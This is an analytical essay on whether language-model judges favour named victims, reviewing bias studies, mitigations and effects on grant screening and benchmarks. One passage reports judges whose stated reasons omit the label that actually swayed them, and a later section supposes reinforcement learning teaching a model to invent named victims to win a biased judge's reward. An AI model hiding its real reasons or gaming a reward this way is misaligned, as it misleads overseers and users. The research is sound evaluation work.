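All six models changed far more verdicts after an emotional rewrite than by chance, and most were clearly affected by the irrelevant detail. If a remark about pasta can change which answer a judge prefers, a sentence about a girl's braids and younger brother might change how it rates the appeal about her. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

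The robustness rate doesn't show which way the verdicts changed, but the judges tended to prefer answers without emotion. They chose the better answer less often when it had an emotional tone, and more often when the worse answer did. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. This is a problem for the argument about named victims because, if judges treated appeals the same way, Rokia's emotional story could lower her score.

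That prediction isn't reliable either. Fear is normal in an appeal for a starving child, unlike in the solution to a maths problem. The rewritten answers also expressed the writer's emotion, whereas an appeal is meant to arouse the reader's. CALM shows that judges respond to features they should ignore, but it gives little basis for predicting whether they would rate a named victim higher or lower.

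Ye and colleagues also found larger biases when the two answers were closer in quality. On the factual questions, one answer was often clearly better, and most changes didn't reverse the verdict. Two appeals that describe exactly the same need would be as close as possible, so even a weak preference for a name could determine which one the judge picks.

CALM mostly tested pairwise comparison, but judges that score one text at a time also respond to irrelevant information. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models use a rubric to score fixed answers to 20 tasks from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the answer was a revision and included a low score from an earlier evaluation, which the researchers had in fact chosen at random. Averaged across tasks and temperatures, these additions lowered the ratings of seven models by 0.025 to 0.706 points, while the eighth showed no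 clear change.

The rubric therefore didn't keep the judges from using information outside it. But the prompt presented the random score as a genuine earlier evaluation, and taking another evaluator's opinion into account is often sensible. A victim's name doesn't appear to be evidence about severity, so a judge might find it easier to ignore. The effect also depended on the task, with an average drop of 0.338 points for factual questions and 0.047 for code reviews. A bias that varies this much between ordinary judging tasks may not carry over unchanged from donations to ratings.

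### Explanations that leave out the cause

A judge's explanations may not reveal whether a name affected its scores. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how well explanations reveal the influence of other details. Six models compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of creative texts, and gave a short reason for each choice. Each text carried an invented label, such as the year it was written or whether its author was educated. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices changed and how often their reasons mentioned the label.

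Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two creative texts 71 percentage points more often when that text was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. It never mentioned the date in its reasons. Swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's choices by 30 points on factual questions and 16 on creative texts, and it never mentioned the date either. Labels that attributed a text to a human or a language model had smaller effects, and the judges mentioned them in at most 2 per cent of cases.

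Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were exceptions on factual questions. Qwen3 mentioned the date 57 per cent of the time and Gemma 46 per cent, but their choices still changed by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning the date didn't stop it from influencing them. On creative texts, Qwen3 mentioned the date only 5 per cent of the time and Gemma never did, although their choices changed by about 30 points.

In their own tests, Ye and colleagues found that judges had both open and hidden biases. Judges openly praised answers for citing a source, even when the source was fake. They also scored answers higher when they knew the answers had been refined, but never gave the refinement as a reason.

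If a judge's rationale for Rokia's high score mentions only hunger and poverty, her name could still have raised the score. A rationale that mentions her name is no more informative, since the judge may use it just to refer to her, as in "Rokia faces starvation." A judge of creative texts, by contrast, has little reason to mention a date unless it matters. Only comparing scores with and without the name can show whether it had an effect.

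### Two meanings of "compassion fade"

One of CALM's 12 biases is called compassion fade, but Ye and colleagues use the term for a judge's tendency to behave differently when it sees the name of a well-known AI model, such as GPT-4, instead of an anonymous label. In psychology, and in Raiyan's preprint, the term refers to the decline in compassion as the number of victims grows, so the CALM bias is not direct evidence about how judges treat victims.

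The two meanings of "compassion fade" are easy to confuse. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, which is about victims, lists compassion fade among known biases in language-model judges without defining it. The rest of the list closely matches CALM's, so the term almost certainly refers to the names of AI models in this paper too.

Those names had little effect. Verdicts stayed the same in 83.5 to 87.7 per cent of cases when the names appeared, compared with 85.6 to 92.5 per cent when the judges repeated the unchanged comparison. For GPT-4 Turbo the two rates were almost identical, at 85.8 and 85.6 per cent. None of these results shows how a judge would respond to a named child or to a larger number of victims.

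### Testing both tasks together

The most direct way to test the carry-over is to give the same models the same matched texts in both tasks. The four texts about the clinic in Kati would work for this, with many other scenarios built the same way. The prompt could change in steps from Raiyan's donor to a judge:

1. A study participant decides how much of $5 to give.
2. A model with no assigned role decides how much of $5 to give.
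3. An adviser recommends how much of $5 another person should give.
4. A judge rates how much the case deserves help.
5. A judge rates how severe the harm to each victim is.

Each prompt needs separate model calls. If the naming effect disappeared at the second step, the models had probably been imitating a study participant. If it lasted through the fourth step and disappeared at the fifth, names would affect what the models recommend but not how they assess harm.

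The test could also show whether the models that favour named victims most as donors do so as judges. For each model, the researcher would calculate one naming effect from its donations and another from its severity ratings, then correlate the two across models. With 16 models, the correlation would have to be about 0.50 or higher to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Random error in the measurements makes this harder, because it lowers the correlation that the researcher observes:

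r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of the donation effect × reliability of the rating effect)

Reliability is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences. If the naming effect has a reliability of 0.6 in both giving and rating, and the true correlation between the two is 0.7, the expected observed correlation is only 0.42, too low to be significant with 16 models. A study of this size could therefore miss a strong connection between giving and rating unless it measured each model's naming effect across many scenarios. But a charity that only wants to know whether its judge is biased can measure the naming effect directly in the judge's ratings.

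## Instructions and procedures that shrink or widen the difference

A charity that finds a naming effect in its judge could change the judge's instructions, edit the appeals before the judge reads them, or correct the scores afterwards. Raiyan tested several instructions in experiments 2 to 6, but on models acting as donors rather than judges. These experiments used the original appeals about Rokia and the famine, which differ in much more than a name, so an instruction that narrowed the gap may not have made the model less sensitive to names. Researchers have tested other remedies on judges, but for different biases.

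### Teaching the model about the effect

Experiment 2 had 3,798 answers. Half of the prompts included the lesson about identified victims that Small and colleagues had given donors. Among those donors, the lesson removed most of the gap by reducing donations to Rokia.

The preprint's averages imply that the models gave the named child about $2.98 with or without the lesson, while their donations to the famine fell from about $2.63 to $2.45. The gap therefore widened from 36 to 54 cents. In people, the lesson reduced donations to the named child instead, though Raiyan describes the models' result as a close match to the human one. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception among the models, giving less to the named child after the lesson and no less to the famine.

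The widening may be due to chance. The p-value of 0.004 is calculated as if every run were a separate answer. If repeated runs gave identical answers, as the averages in experiment 1 suggest, p would be about 0.3.

Experiment 3 gives another reason for doubt. It compared three wordings of the lesson over 5,685 answers:

| Wording | d |
|---|---|
| People react more strongly to specific people than to statistics | 0.35 |
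| People react less strongly to statistics than to specific people | 0.30 |
| Favouring identifiable victims is irrational, so be consistent and give where money does the most good | 0.27 |

The wording in the top row nearly matches the lesson in experiment 2. Its d of 0.35 corresponds to a gap of roughly 37 cents, about the same as in experiment 2 without any lesson, so the extra 18 cents seen with the lesson did not reappear.

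The gap barely differed between the three wordings (p = 0.66), even though one was a plain instruction to be consistent. The models may have been unable to follow that instruction, because each call included only one appeal and so gave them no other donation to match. The instruction to give where money does the most good could also favour Rokia, because only her appeal includes a promise of results. Experiment 3 had no condition without a lesson, so it can't show whether any of the wordings is better than none.

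Raiyan's summary table of remedies lists the lesson as reducing d from 0.35 to 0.19, but this conflicts with the main text. The 0.19 matches the size of the fall in donations to the famine, not the gap that remained after the lesson. When d is calculated from the dollar amounts, it rises from about 0.37 to about 0.56.

### Showing both causes together

Experiment 4 compared separate and joint evaluation over 3,903 answers. Models that read only one appeal gave $2.94 when it was about the named child and $2.78 when it was about the famine (d = 0.14). Models that read both gave $2.85. Raiyan compares this with the $2.94 for the named child alone, finds d = 0.07, and concludes that joint evaluation halves the effect.

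That conclusion doesn't follow, because the $2.85 appears to be a single donation in response to the combined appeal and so can't show which cause the model preferred. The amount is almost exactly halfway between $2.94 and $2.78. Any donation at the midpoint would differ from the named child's by half the original gap, even if the model's preference hadn't changed.

The models also had to divide $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis, and themselves. They gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, a gap of $1.19. This is about seven times the gap in separate evaluation and goes against Raiyan's conclusion.

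Splitting a budget can turn a slight preference into a large difference, because every dollar for one cause is a dollar less for the other. Suppose a model would give away $3 and slightly favours Rokia's cause. It might give $3 to either cause when it sees one alone, but all $3 to Rokia when it sees both. The $1.19 therefore shows that the models favoured Rokia in this task, but not that their preference was seven times as strong. Some of the $1.19 may also be due to the order of the causes, since the prompt always listed Rokia first.

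The three averages, including the $1.31 that the models kept, add up to $5.06, which is over the $5 limit. Raiyan attributes this to rounding, but rounding three averages to the nearest cent can change their total by at most 1.5 cents. Either some replies exceeded the limit or the averages come from different sets of answers.

The gap in separate evaluation fell from 33 cents at temperature 0 to 10 cents at 0.7, a larger change than the supposed benefit of joint evaluation. If a charity switches its judge to pairwise comparison, that may not remove a preference for named victims, and it could make a weak preference decide more cases.

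### Sums and feelings

In experiment 5, models received either five arithmetic problems or five questions about feelings before the appeal. The questions about feelings asked, for example, what they felt on hearing the word "baby" or imagining a newborn kitten. Over 3,701 answers, the named child received $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the questions about feelings (d = 0.51), while donations to the famine rose by about 10 cents. The named child therefore received roughly 8 cents more than the famine after the arithmetic and 49 cents more after the questions about feelings. Averaged over the two tasks, this gap was similar at both temperatures.

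The summary table lists arithmetic as cutting the effect from 0.51 to 0.08, a reduction of 84 per cent, but 0.51 is the difference between donations to the named child after the two tasks. It doesn't measure the gap between the named child and the famine, nor is it a baseline, because every model in the experiment did one task or the other.

The closest available baseline is the condition in experiment 6 without a reasoning instruction, where the named child received $3.00 and d was 0.15. Compared with that, arithmetic lowered the donation to her by 16 cents, and the questions about feelings raised it by 35 cents. On this rough comparison, most of the contrast comes from the questions about feelings, and arithmetic reduces d by about half.

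Raiyan interprets the result as a contrast between deliberate and emotional processing. A simpler possibility is that words in the prompt like "baby", "home" and "reuniting with a loved one" made the model respond more warmly to a text about a child and her family. Questions about feelings towards thunderstorms or traffic would help separate the two explanations. The required reply format also had no place for answers to either task, so it isn't clear that every model did the sums.

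If earlier text can change a donation by 50 cents, an emotional appeal might change the score of the next appeal a judge reads in the same conversation. Scoring each appeal in a new conversation avoids this but requires repeating the instructions every time.

### Four reasoning instructions

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Experiment 6 compared three such instructions with none, over 8,238 answers.

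| Instruction | Named child | Famine | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The empathetic instruction directed the model to focus on the victims' feelings, suffering and daily lives. The utilitarian one directed it to consider lives saved per dollar and how to maximise total welfare. Only the utilitarian instruction removed the average gap, mainly because donations to the famine rose by 40 cents. Human donors who had done calculations also showed little gap, but that was because they gave less to Rokia.

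The standard instruction nearly tripled d. Raiyan's explanation is that sympathy for the named child builds up as the model reasons, because each emotional sentence leads to another. The experiment didn't test this, and three of its features make the explanation doubtful.

The "standard" instruction wasn't neutral. It told the model to think about the situation, the impact of the donation, how many people could be helped and the most effective use of charitable dollars. Most of these are closer to cost-effectiveness than to emotion. Unlike the famine appeal, Rokia's appeal describes the impact of a gift, which could explain why thinking about impact helped her.

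The reply format also put the donation before the reasoning, so the written explanation and the distress ratings both came too late to influence the donation. A model that followed the format without reasoning first was responding to the wording of the instruction, not to a chain of thought.

The empathetic instruction raised donations to both causes but produced a narrower gap than the standard instruction. If emotional reasoning drives the increase, the gap should have been widest with the empathetic instruction.

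Raiyan acknowledges that someone still needs to check the explanation against the models' written reasoning. A simple experiment would keep the instruction the same and move the reasoning before the donation in half the trials. If sympathy builds during reasoning, the gap should widen more when the reasoning comes first.

### What a utilitarian instruction would do to a judge

Raiyan recommends telling models that allocate resources to reason about "expected impact per dollar, number of beneficiaries, and cost-effectiveness". This instruction may suit a judge that allocates a charity's money, if the charity has already decided to fund whatever produces the most welfare. But it imposes that moral view on every case, and some philosophers reject the view.

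Telling a judge to consider cost-effectiveness could replace one error in its severity ratings with another. Suppose two girls are equally ill, and treating one costs $60 while treating the other costs $6,000. Their severity ratings should be the same, but the judge might rate the second girl's illness as less severe because her treatment is expensive.

The judge also needs facts that many appeals leave out. Neither original appeal states how many lives a dollar would save, so a model that follows the instruction has to guess. An average gap near zero can also hide opposite errors, with some models favouring the child and others the famine victims, so a charity would have to test the instruction on the model it uses.

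### Telling a judge to ignore something

Kapetanovic and colleagues used an actual judging task to test whether instructions would stop a made-up earlier score from lowering the judge's own. GPT-4.1 scored one summary from 0 to 5 with each of two remedies. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores and similar information, and the other was chain-of-thought prompting that required the judge to analyse each criterion separately.

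| Prompt | Score without the earlier score | Score with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Each criterion separately | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the shift, and analysing each criterion made it larger. With the warning, the scores affected by the earlier evaluation rose from 3.82 to 4.04, but the other scores rose by about as much. The warning could therefore have looked successful to someone who checked only the affected scores. A charity testing a warning about names would likewise need to compare named and unnamed appeals under the new prompt, instead of checking whether Rokia's score has changed.

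The warning worked much better on a labelling task, in which GPT-4.1 classified 219 marketing messages with or without an incorrect label from an earlier stage. The incorrect label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points under the usual prompt and by 5.5 points when it reasoned step by step. With the warning, the estimated loss was zero (95 per cent interval from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6). Step-by-step reasoning also lowered accuracy from 76.3 to 68.0 per cent when there was no incorrect label.

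The warning increased total tokens by 6.2 per cent on the summary task, and the step-by-step instruction increased them by 17.7 per cent. Both increases are small, but the mixed results come from one model on two tasks. Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite work by Sumita and others in which making models aware of cognitive biases effectively reduced those biases. A warning about victims' names is therefore worth testing before anyone relies on it. It might overcorrect and lead the judge to penalise any appeal that names someone.

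### Removing names

Removing a victim's name from an appeal keeps the name from changing the judge's score. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving any irrelevant information out of the prompt when possible, but they didn't test doing so. No one seems to have published a test of removing victims' names from appeals.

Removing only the name may not shrink the difference much, since adding a name alone didn't raise donations in Raiyan's ninth experiment. Without Rokia's name, her appeal would still be a vivid account of one child, and a judge could still rate it higher than figures about a famine.

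Removing the whole story discards facts that matter, such as a child's age and weight. A charity could instead have another model rewrite each appeal as a short list of facts, including the victims' ages, their illness, their chance of survival and the cost of treatment. This requires an extra model call for every appeal and may introduce mistakes. The charity would need to rewrite all appeals, including those without names, because otherwise the rewriting would add another difference between them.

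Removing the victim's name and story is best suited to ratings of severity. If the judge has to predict how much money an appeal will raise, it should see both, because donors will see them.

### Averaging two versions

Another option is to score each appeal with and without the name and average the two scores. Let q be the score without a name and b the number of points that a name adds. The average is

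[(q + b) + q] / 2 = q + b/2

If the charity does this only for appeals that arrive with a name, half of the bias remains, because unnamed appeals still score q. To remove the gap, it would also have to write a named version of every unnamed appeal. Every score would then be q + b/2, which produces the same ranking as scoring only the unnamed versions but takes twice as many calls.

Averaging the scores with and without a name is worse than removing the name if a name helps some victims more than others. Suppose it adds 1 point for a baby and 0.2 for an elderly man in equal need. After averaging, the baby is still 0.4 points ahead, while removing both names leaves them equal. Inventing a name for one child among three million could also mislead the judge.

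Averaging makes more sense for the order of two appeals, because both orders are equally genuine. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tested this on judges that chose between two answers. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 comparisons, averaging the judge's confidence over both orders gave the lowest position-related error, 6.1 per cent on the study's measure. The error was 11.7 per cent when the measure also covered answer length, the developer of the answering model and combinations of all three. Averaging over order doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, and there is no reason to expect it to correct one for named victims.

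### Scoring need and number separately

Staff could ask the model how severe the harm is to each victim and, in a separate call, how many victims there are. Software would then combine the answers with a fixed formula. Staff can check the victim count against the appeal, and a model that responds weakly to large numbers can no longer lower the score of a large disaster.

A prompt that made GPT-4.1 analyse each criterion separately widened the shift. This is the closest test to combining separate answers outside the model, but it is weak evidence about that method because GPT-4.1 still chose the final score itself.

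A separate rubric wouldn't remove a naming effect. If the formula multiplies severity by the number of victims, and a name raises the severity rating from 8 to 8.5, then one named girl scores 8.5, one unnamed girl 8, and eight unnamed girls 64. The name no longer makes much difference when the named girl is compared with a group, but she still scores higher than the one unnamed girl.

The charity must also choose how much weight to give the number of victims. Multiplication counts every victim equally, while a logarithm gives less weight to each additional victim. Multiplication would also reward charities for reporting the widest possible count, such as everyone "affected" by a food shortage instead of those who are starving. The choice is at least visible in the formula, where people can question and change it. The method requires a second model call and an agreed definition of a victim.

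### Correcting the judge's verdicts afterwards

A charity could correct the judge's output instead of changing what the judge reads. A judge is calibrated if, when it is 80 per cent confident that the first of two answers is better, people prefer that answer 80 per cent of the time. Multicalibration requires this to hold within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those in which the first answer is longer.

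*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies this idea with a method called CallM:

1. Collect comparisons for which people have already chosen the better answer.
2. Have the judge read each comparison once and state its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the first answer is better.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtract one embedding from the other. Compress the difference into between 4 and 32 numbers.
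4. Give these numbers and the judge's confidence to an algorithm called MCGrad, which searches for groups where the judge is systematically over- or underconfident and adjusts its confidence.
5. Apply the same adjustments to new comparisons, and choose the first answer if the corrected confidence is at least 0.5.

The study defines the bias for a group g as

bias_g = max over I of | E[Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1, f(X) ∈ I] |

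Here X is a comparison and f(X) is the judge's confidence in the first answer. Y is 1 if people preferred that answer and 0 otherwise, g(X) = 1 means the comparison is in the group, and I is a range of confidence. Suppose the group is the comparisons where only the first appeal names its victim. If the judge is 80 per cent confident in the named appeal but people prefer it only 65 per cent of the time, the bias is at least 0.15. CallM would lower the judge's confidence in such cases towards 65 per cent.

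With Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CallM reduced the median error by about 64 per cent for position, 60 per cent for answer length and 46 per cent for a preference for models from the judge's own developer. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points over five datasets. The method found these biases without a list of groups to examine. Supplying the groups reduced the error for answer length by about another 32 per cent on average, so a charity worried about names has reason to specify which appeals contain them.

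The main cost is human verdicts. With 73,900 comparisons, the remaining position error was 2.8 per cent, but with only 709 it was 13.4 per cent. Rare groups are harder to correct. When the algorithm knows the group, the study proves that

bias_g ≤ max over I of α τ_g / P(g(X) = 1, f(X) ∈ I)

where α is the amount of miscalibration that the method tolerates and τ_g measures random variation, which grows with the square root of the group's share of comparisons. If named victims appear in a tenth as many comparisons and nothing else changes, the guarantee becomes about 3.2 times weaker (√10).

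The proofs and tests cover only pairwise comparison, so the method isn't yet ready for a judge that scores one appeal at a time. The method also corrects a statistical pattern without establishing its cause. For example, named appeals might score too high because of their length rather than the names.

A more basic problem is that CallM treats human preferences as correct. If people choose the named child 65 per cent of the time when both children are in equal need, the method will preserve that preference, or add it to a judge that had none. The charity could avoid this by having people compare versions without names, then using their verdicts to correct the judge's responses to the named versions. Whoever writes the versions without names would still have to decide which other details to remove.

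## What the bias would do to automated evaluation

Nobody has yet shown that language-model judges favour named victims. If they do, how much it matters depends on how an organisation uses the scores. If naming a victim adds a third of a point to an appeal's score, a charity whose staff read every appeal anyway may lose little. But where a charity funds only the top-scoring tenth of appeals, the same difference can change which appeals get money.

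### From scores to decisions

Suppose a name adds b points to a score, and scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so that d = b/σ. When two cases are equally deserving and only one names its victim, the named case ranks first with probability

P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 0.22, roughly Raiyan's headline figure for donations, the named case ranks first 56 per cent of the time. With d = 1.0, it does so 76 per cent of the time.

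Now suppose only the highest-scoring cases pass, and so few cases name a victim that they don't affect the cut-off. The pass rate for named cases is

1 − Φ(z − d)

where z is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the average score of unnamed cases. For the top 10 per cent, z is about 1.28.

| Who passes | Unnamed cases | Named cases, d = 0.22 | Named cases, d = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
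| Top half | 50% | 59% | 84% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 14% | 39% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 1.8% | 9.2% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show that the same bias matters more when fewer cases can pass. If d were 1.0, a name would make a case 1.7 times as likely to reach the top half and about 9 times as likely to reach the top 1 per cent.

The two formulas usually need different values of σ. When comparing two equally deserving cases, σ is the standard deviation of scores among cases of equal merit, whereas for the cut-off it is the standard deviation across all applications, which is normally much larger. If a name adds 0.3 points and these standard deviations are 0.3 and 1.36, the same judge has d = 1.0 when comparing equally deserving cases and d = 0.22 at the cut-off.

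Averaging more runs of the judge can make the problem worse. If the spread of 0.3 points between equals is entirely random variation between runs, averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.09 points. The named case then ranks first about 99 per cent of the time, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

### Screening applications

According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models to find research proposals that are unlikely to succeed. Humans then quickly review those proposals to catch mistakes before any are rejected.

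That review would limit the damage from a naming effect. If the model marked the bottom quarter for rejection, it would mark only 19 per cent of named proposals if the effect were d = 0.22, and 5 per cent if it were d = 1.0. Experts could restore an unnamed proposal that was in the bottom quarter by mistake. A weak named proposal that the model failed to mark would presumably go on to the usual review, so the main harm would be extra work for reviewers. A charity that funded the highest-scoring proposals without expert review would lack this protection.

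*SAGE* (2026) describes a more detailed system, which a foundation's reviewers tried on real applications. It judges each application on 228 small points under 8 criteria, cites evidence, and combines the judgments into a draft review for a person to check. This detail makes errors easier to find, but if a child's story raised the judgments on many points at once, combining them would preserve the increase.

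*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* mentions that AI already sometimes helps assess citizens' financial requests, which is probably the recorded use closest to rating appeals for aid. Every applicant is an identified person, so a name wouldn't give one an advantage over another, though a more vivid story might.

Models have also influenced decisions to end grants. ACLS (2026), a council of scholarly societies, is suing to restore the funding of the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency. It says documents from the case show that officials used ChatGPT to identify "DEI programs" and help decide which grants to terminate. This is the plaintiffs' account, and ChatGPT was asked to classify grants by subject rather than weigh anyone's need.

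None of these sources reports that a victim's name changed a decision.

### Rating the severity of harm

Researchers already use language-model judges to rate harmful or unfair text. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) used a judge to score how biased models' answers were. *AccessEval* (2025) used judges to score answers from 1 to 10 in a test for bias against disabled people. There seems to be no published account of an organisation routinely using a language model to rank incidents by severity, so what follows is inference.

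A judge that rates incidents has to consider how many people were harmed as well as what the text says. Suppose staff at an online platform read only reports that score at least 7 out of 10, and a report of harm to one person scores 8. If the score fell by 5 per cent for every tenfold increase in victims, about the rate at which donations fell in Raiyan's experiment, the same harm to 100,000 people would score

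8 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 6.2

and nobody would read the report. A judge that ignored the number of victims would give both reports an 8. Staff would then see the larger incident, but it would have no priority over the smaller one.

The way reports arrive could also matter. If 40 victims each report the same scam, staff may see 40 entries with a score of 8. If a bank sends one report about all 40 customers and the judge ignores the number of victims, staff see a single entry with the same score. The same harm then gets much less attention, even if neither version names anyone.

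### Scoring answers to moral questions

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, among the common uses of judges. AccessEval is an example on a moral subject. Some moral tests don't rely on a language-model judge. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had 590 people compare answers to moral scenarios.

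Suppose a judge gives b extra points to any answer that mentions a named victim. If two models' answers have average quality q₁ and q₂, and shares s₁ and s₂ of them mention such a victim, the expected difference in their benchmark scores is

(q₁ − q₂) + b(s₁ − s₂)

With b = 0.3, a model that names a victim in 60 per cent of its answers gains 0.15 points over a model that names one in 10 per cent. It would therefore rank higher even if its answers were really 0.1 points worse.

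The bias cancels if both models name victims equally often, or if the name is in the question and the judge adds the same amount to every model's answer. Many comparisons between models may therefore be safe even with a biased judge. If the models name victims at different rates, adding more questions reduces the random error but not the bias, b(s₁ − s₂). The bias also doesn't cancel when a developer compares a model's score with a fixed pass mark.

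Kilov and colleagues give a reason not to trust a judge just because it does well on standard moral scenarios. The models they tested did at least as well as people on scenarios from earlier research, where the morally relevant facts are obvious. When the researchers hid those facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying them. These models are now old, and they were answering questions rather than judging. But a judge reading about a child also has to separate relevant facts, such as her hunger, from irrelevant ones, such as her braids.

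### When scores become rewards

Al Masoud and colleagues also list reinforcement learning, in which a judge can score a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more common. If the judge gives extra points for named victims, the model could learn to include named victims in its answers.

A common form of this training rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

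new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

For two answers that are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of the one with a named victim by exp(b/β), which is about 20 when b = 0.3 and β = 0.1. If 5 per cent of the model's answers named a victim before training, about 51 per cent would afterwards. Real training may stop well short of this, and no one seems to have reported this particular change.

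The model could then answer a question about hospital funding with a story about an invented 34-year-old nurse named Maria. Users would get more answers like this, and the judge's scores would rise as if the answers had improved.

### Why agreement with people can miss the bias

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *AccessEval* reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between three judges and human raters, and concludes that the judges are reliable. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, the judge's ratings differed from individual people's ratings about as much as those people's ratings differed from each other.

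A correlation can miss a naming effect even when the human raters have none. If a share s of the cases name a victim, and names are unrelated to merit, the effect multiplies the correlation by

1 / √[1 + s(1 − s)d²]

If 5 per cent of cases name the victim and the bias is d = 1.0, a correlation of 0.86 falls to 0.84, a drop no larger than the difference between AccessEval's two best judges. If the bias is d = 0.22, the correlation falls by about 0.001.

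*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a language-model judge's average scores with people's for submissions that people had produced with two families of models. The judge gave GPT-family submissions an average of 3.85, and people gave them 3.52. For Claude-family submissions, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge's average was higher for both families, and the gap was about 0.18 points larger for GPT, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

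Researchers could make the same comparison for named and unnamed victims, but it would measure only

judge's naming effect − people's naming effect

If the judge and the people both add 0.3 points for a name, the difference between them is zero. More human raters would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the bias they share with the judge. Kilov and colleagues compare this kind of problem to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller.

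Expert ratings can have the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compares models' ratings with expert scores for Swedish medical research fellowships from the 1990s. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold reported that reviewers for these fellowships had scored women lower than equally productive men. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

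Comparing a judge's average ratings with those of human raters may well reveal the judge's preference for named victims, since recent experiments found that identifying a victim had little or no effect on people. The comparison is less likely to reveal that a judge responds weakly to the number of victims, because people often do too.

Human ratings may also not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. The 16.7 per cent comes from only three pairs of prompts, so it may not apply to other wording.

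The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by an average of 13 points. Keeping only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, so the choice of raters can change what counts as the correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent rater can still be wrong.

They argue that a judge's high agreement with people is meaningless if those people answer without real opinions. This holds when people's errors follow a pattern. If people reliably underrate harms to large groups, a model can learn to do the same, and its agreement with them will be high because both make the same error. The claim is too strong when the answers are random, because a judge can't predict random answers and its agreement would be low.

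### What applicants would learn to write

Applicants who discover that applications with named victims score well have a reason to name one. No one seems to have studied applicants writing for language-model judges, but the effect on a funding round is easy to calculate. The table assumes that the top 10 per cent of applications pass and that names are unrelated to merit.

| Applications with a named victim | Pass rate with a name, d = 0.22 | Without, d = 0.22 | Pass rate with a name, d = 1.0 | Without, d = 1.0 |
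|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 14% | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| Half | 12% | 8% | 17% | 3% |
| Nearly all | 10% | 7% | 10% | 1% |

The first applicants to name a victim gain the most. Once nearly everyone does it, applications that name a victim pass no more often than they would if nobody did, but an applicant who leaves out the name does much worse. Each applicant therefore has a reason to keep naming victims even though applicants as a group no longer benefit.

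A judge that favoured named victims would disadvantage applicants who can't easily name one. A clinic may have to protect its patients' privacy, and a vaccination programme can't name the children who would otherwise fall ill. Other applicants could invent a victim or pressure a real one to appear in the application. If the judge penalised names instead, charities might remove relevant personal details.

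### Whether a panel of judges would help

Some of Raiyan's models gave more to the named child and others gave more to the famine victims, so a panel of different models might partly cancel the bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was 87 cents in favour of the child and GPT-5.2's was 68 cents in favour of the famine victims, which average to about 10 cents in favour of the child.

That pair is a convenient choice. The 16 models' gaps averaged 30 cents in favour of the child, with a standard deviation of about 80 cents. Panels of four randomly chosen models would also be expected to average 30 cents, with a standard deviation of about 40 cents. Mixing models would therefore protect a charity from choosing an extreme one, but it wouldn't remove a bias that most of them share. The numbers for judges could be very different.

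The evidence on panels in other tasks is mixed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with human raters more closely than one large judge did. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

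Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a bias of this kind. Their judges recognised over 96 per cent of valid outputs but fewer than 25 per cent of invalid ones. On feedback about 366 student programs, the maximum error of the best panel of 14 models was about twice that of a correction based on a small set of human labels. Such a correction is much easier for feedback on programs than for ratings of suffering, because people can check whether the feedback is right.

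Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a text's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Several judges could agree closely because they all rely on length.

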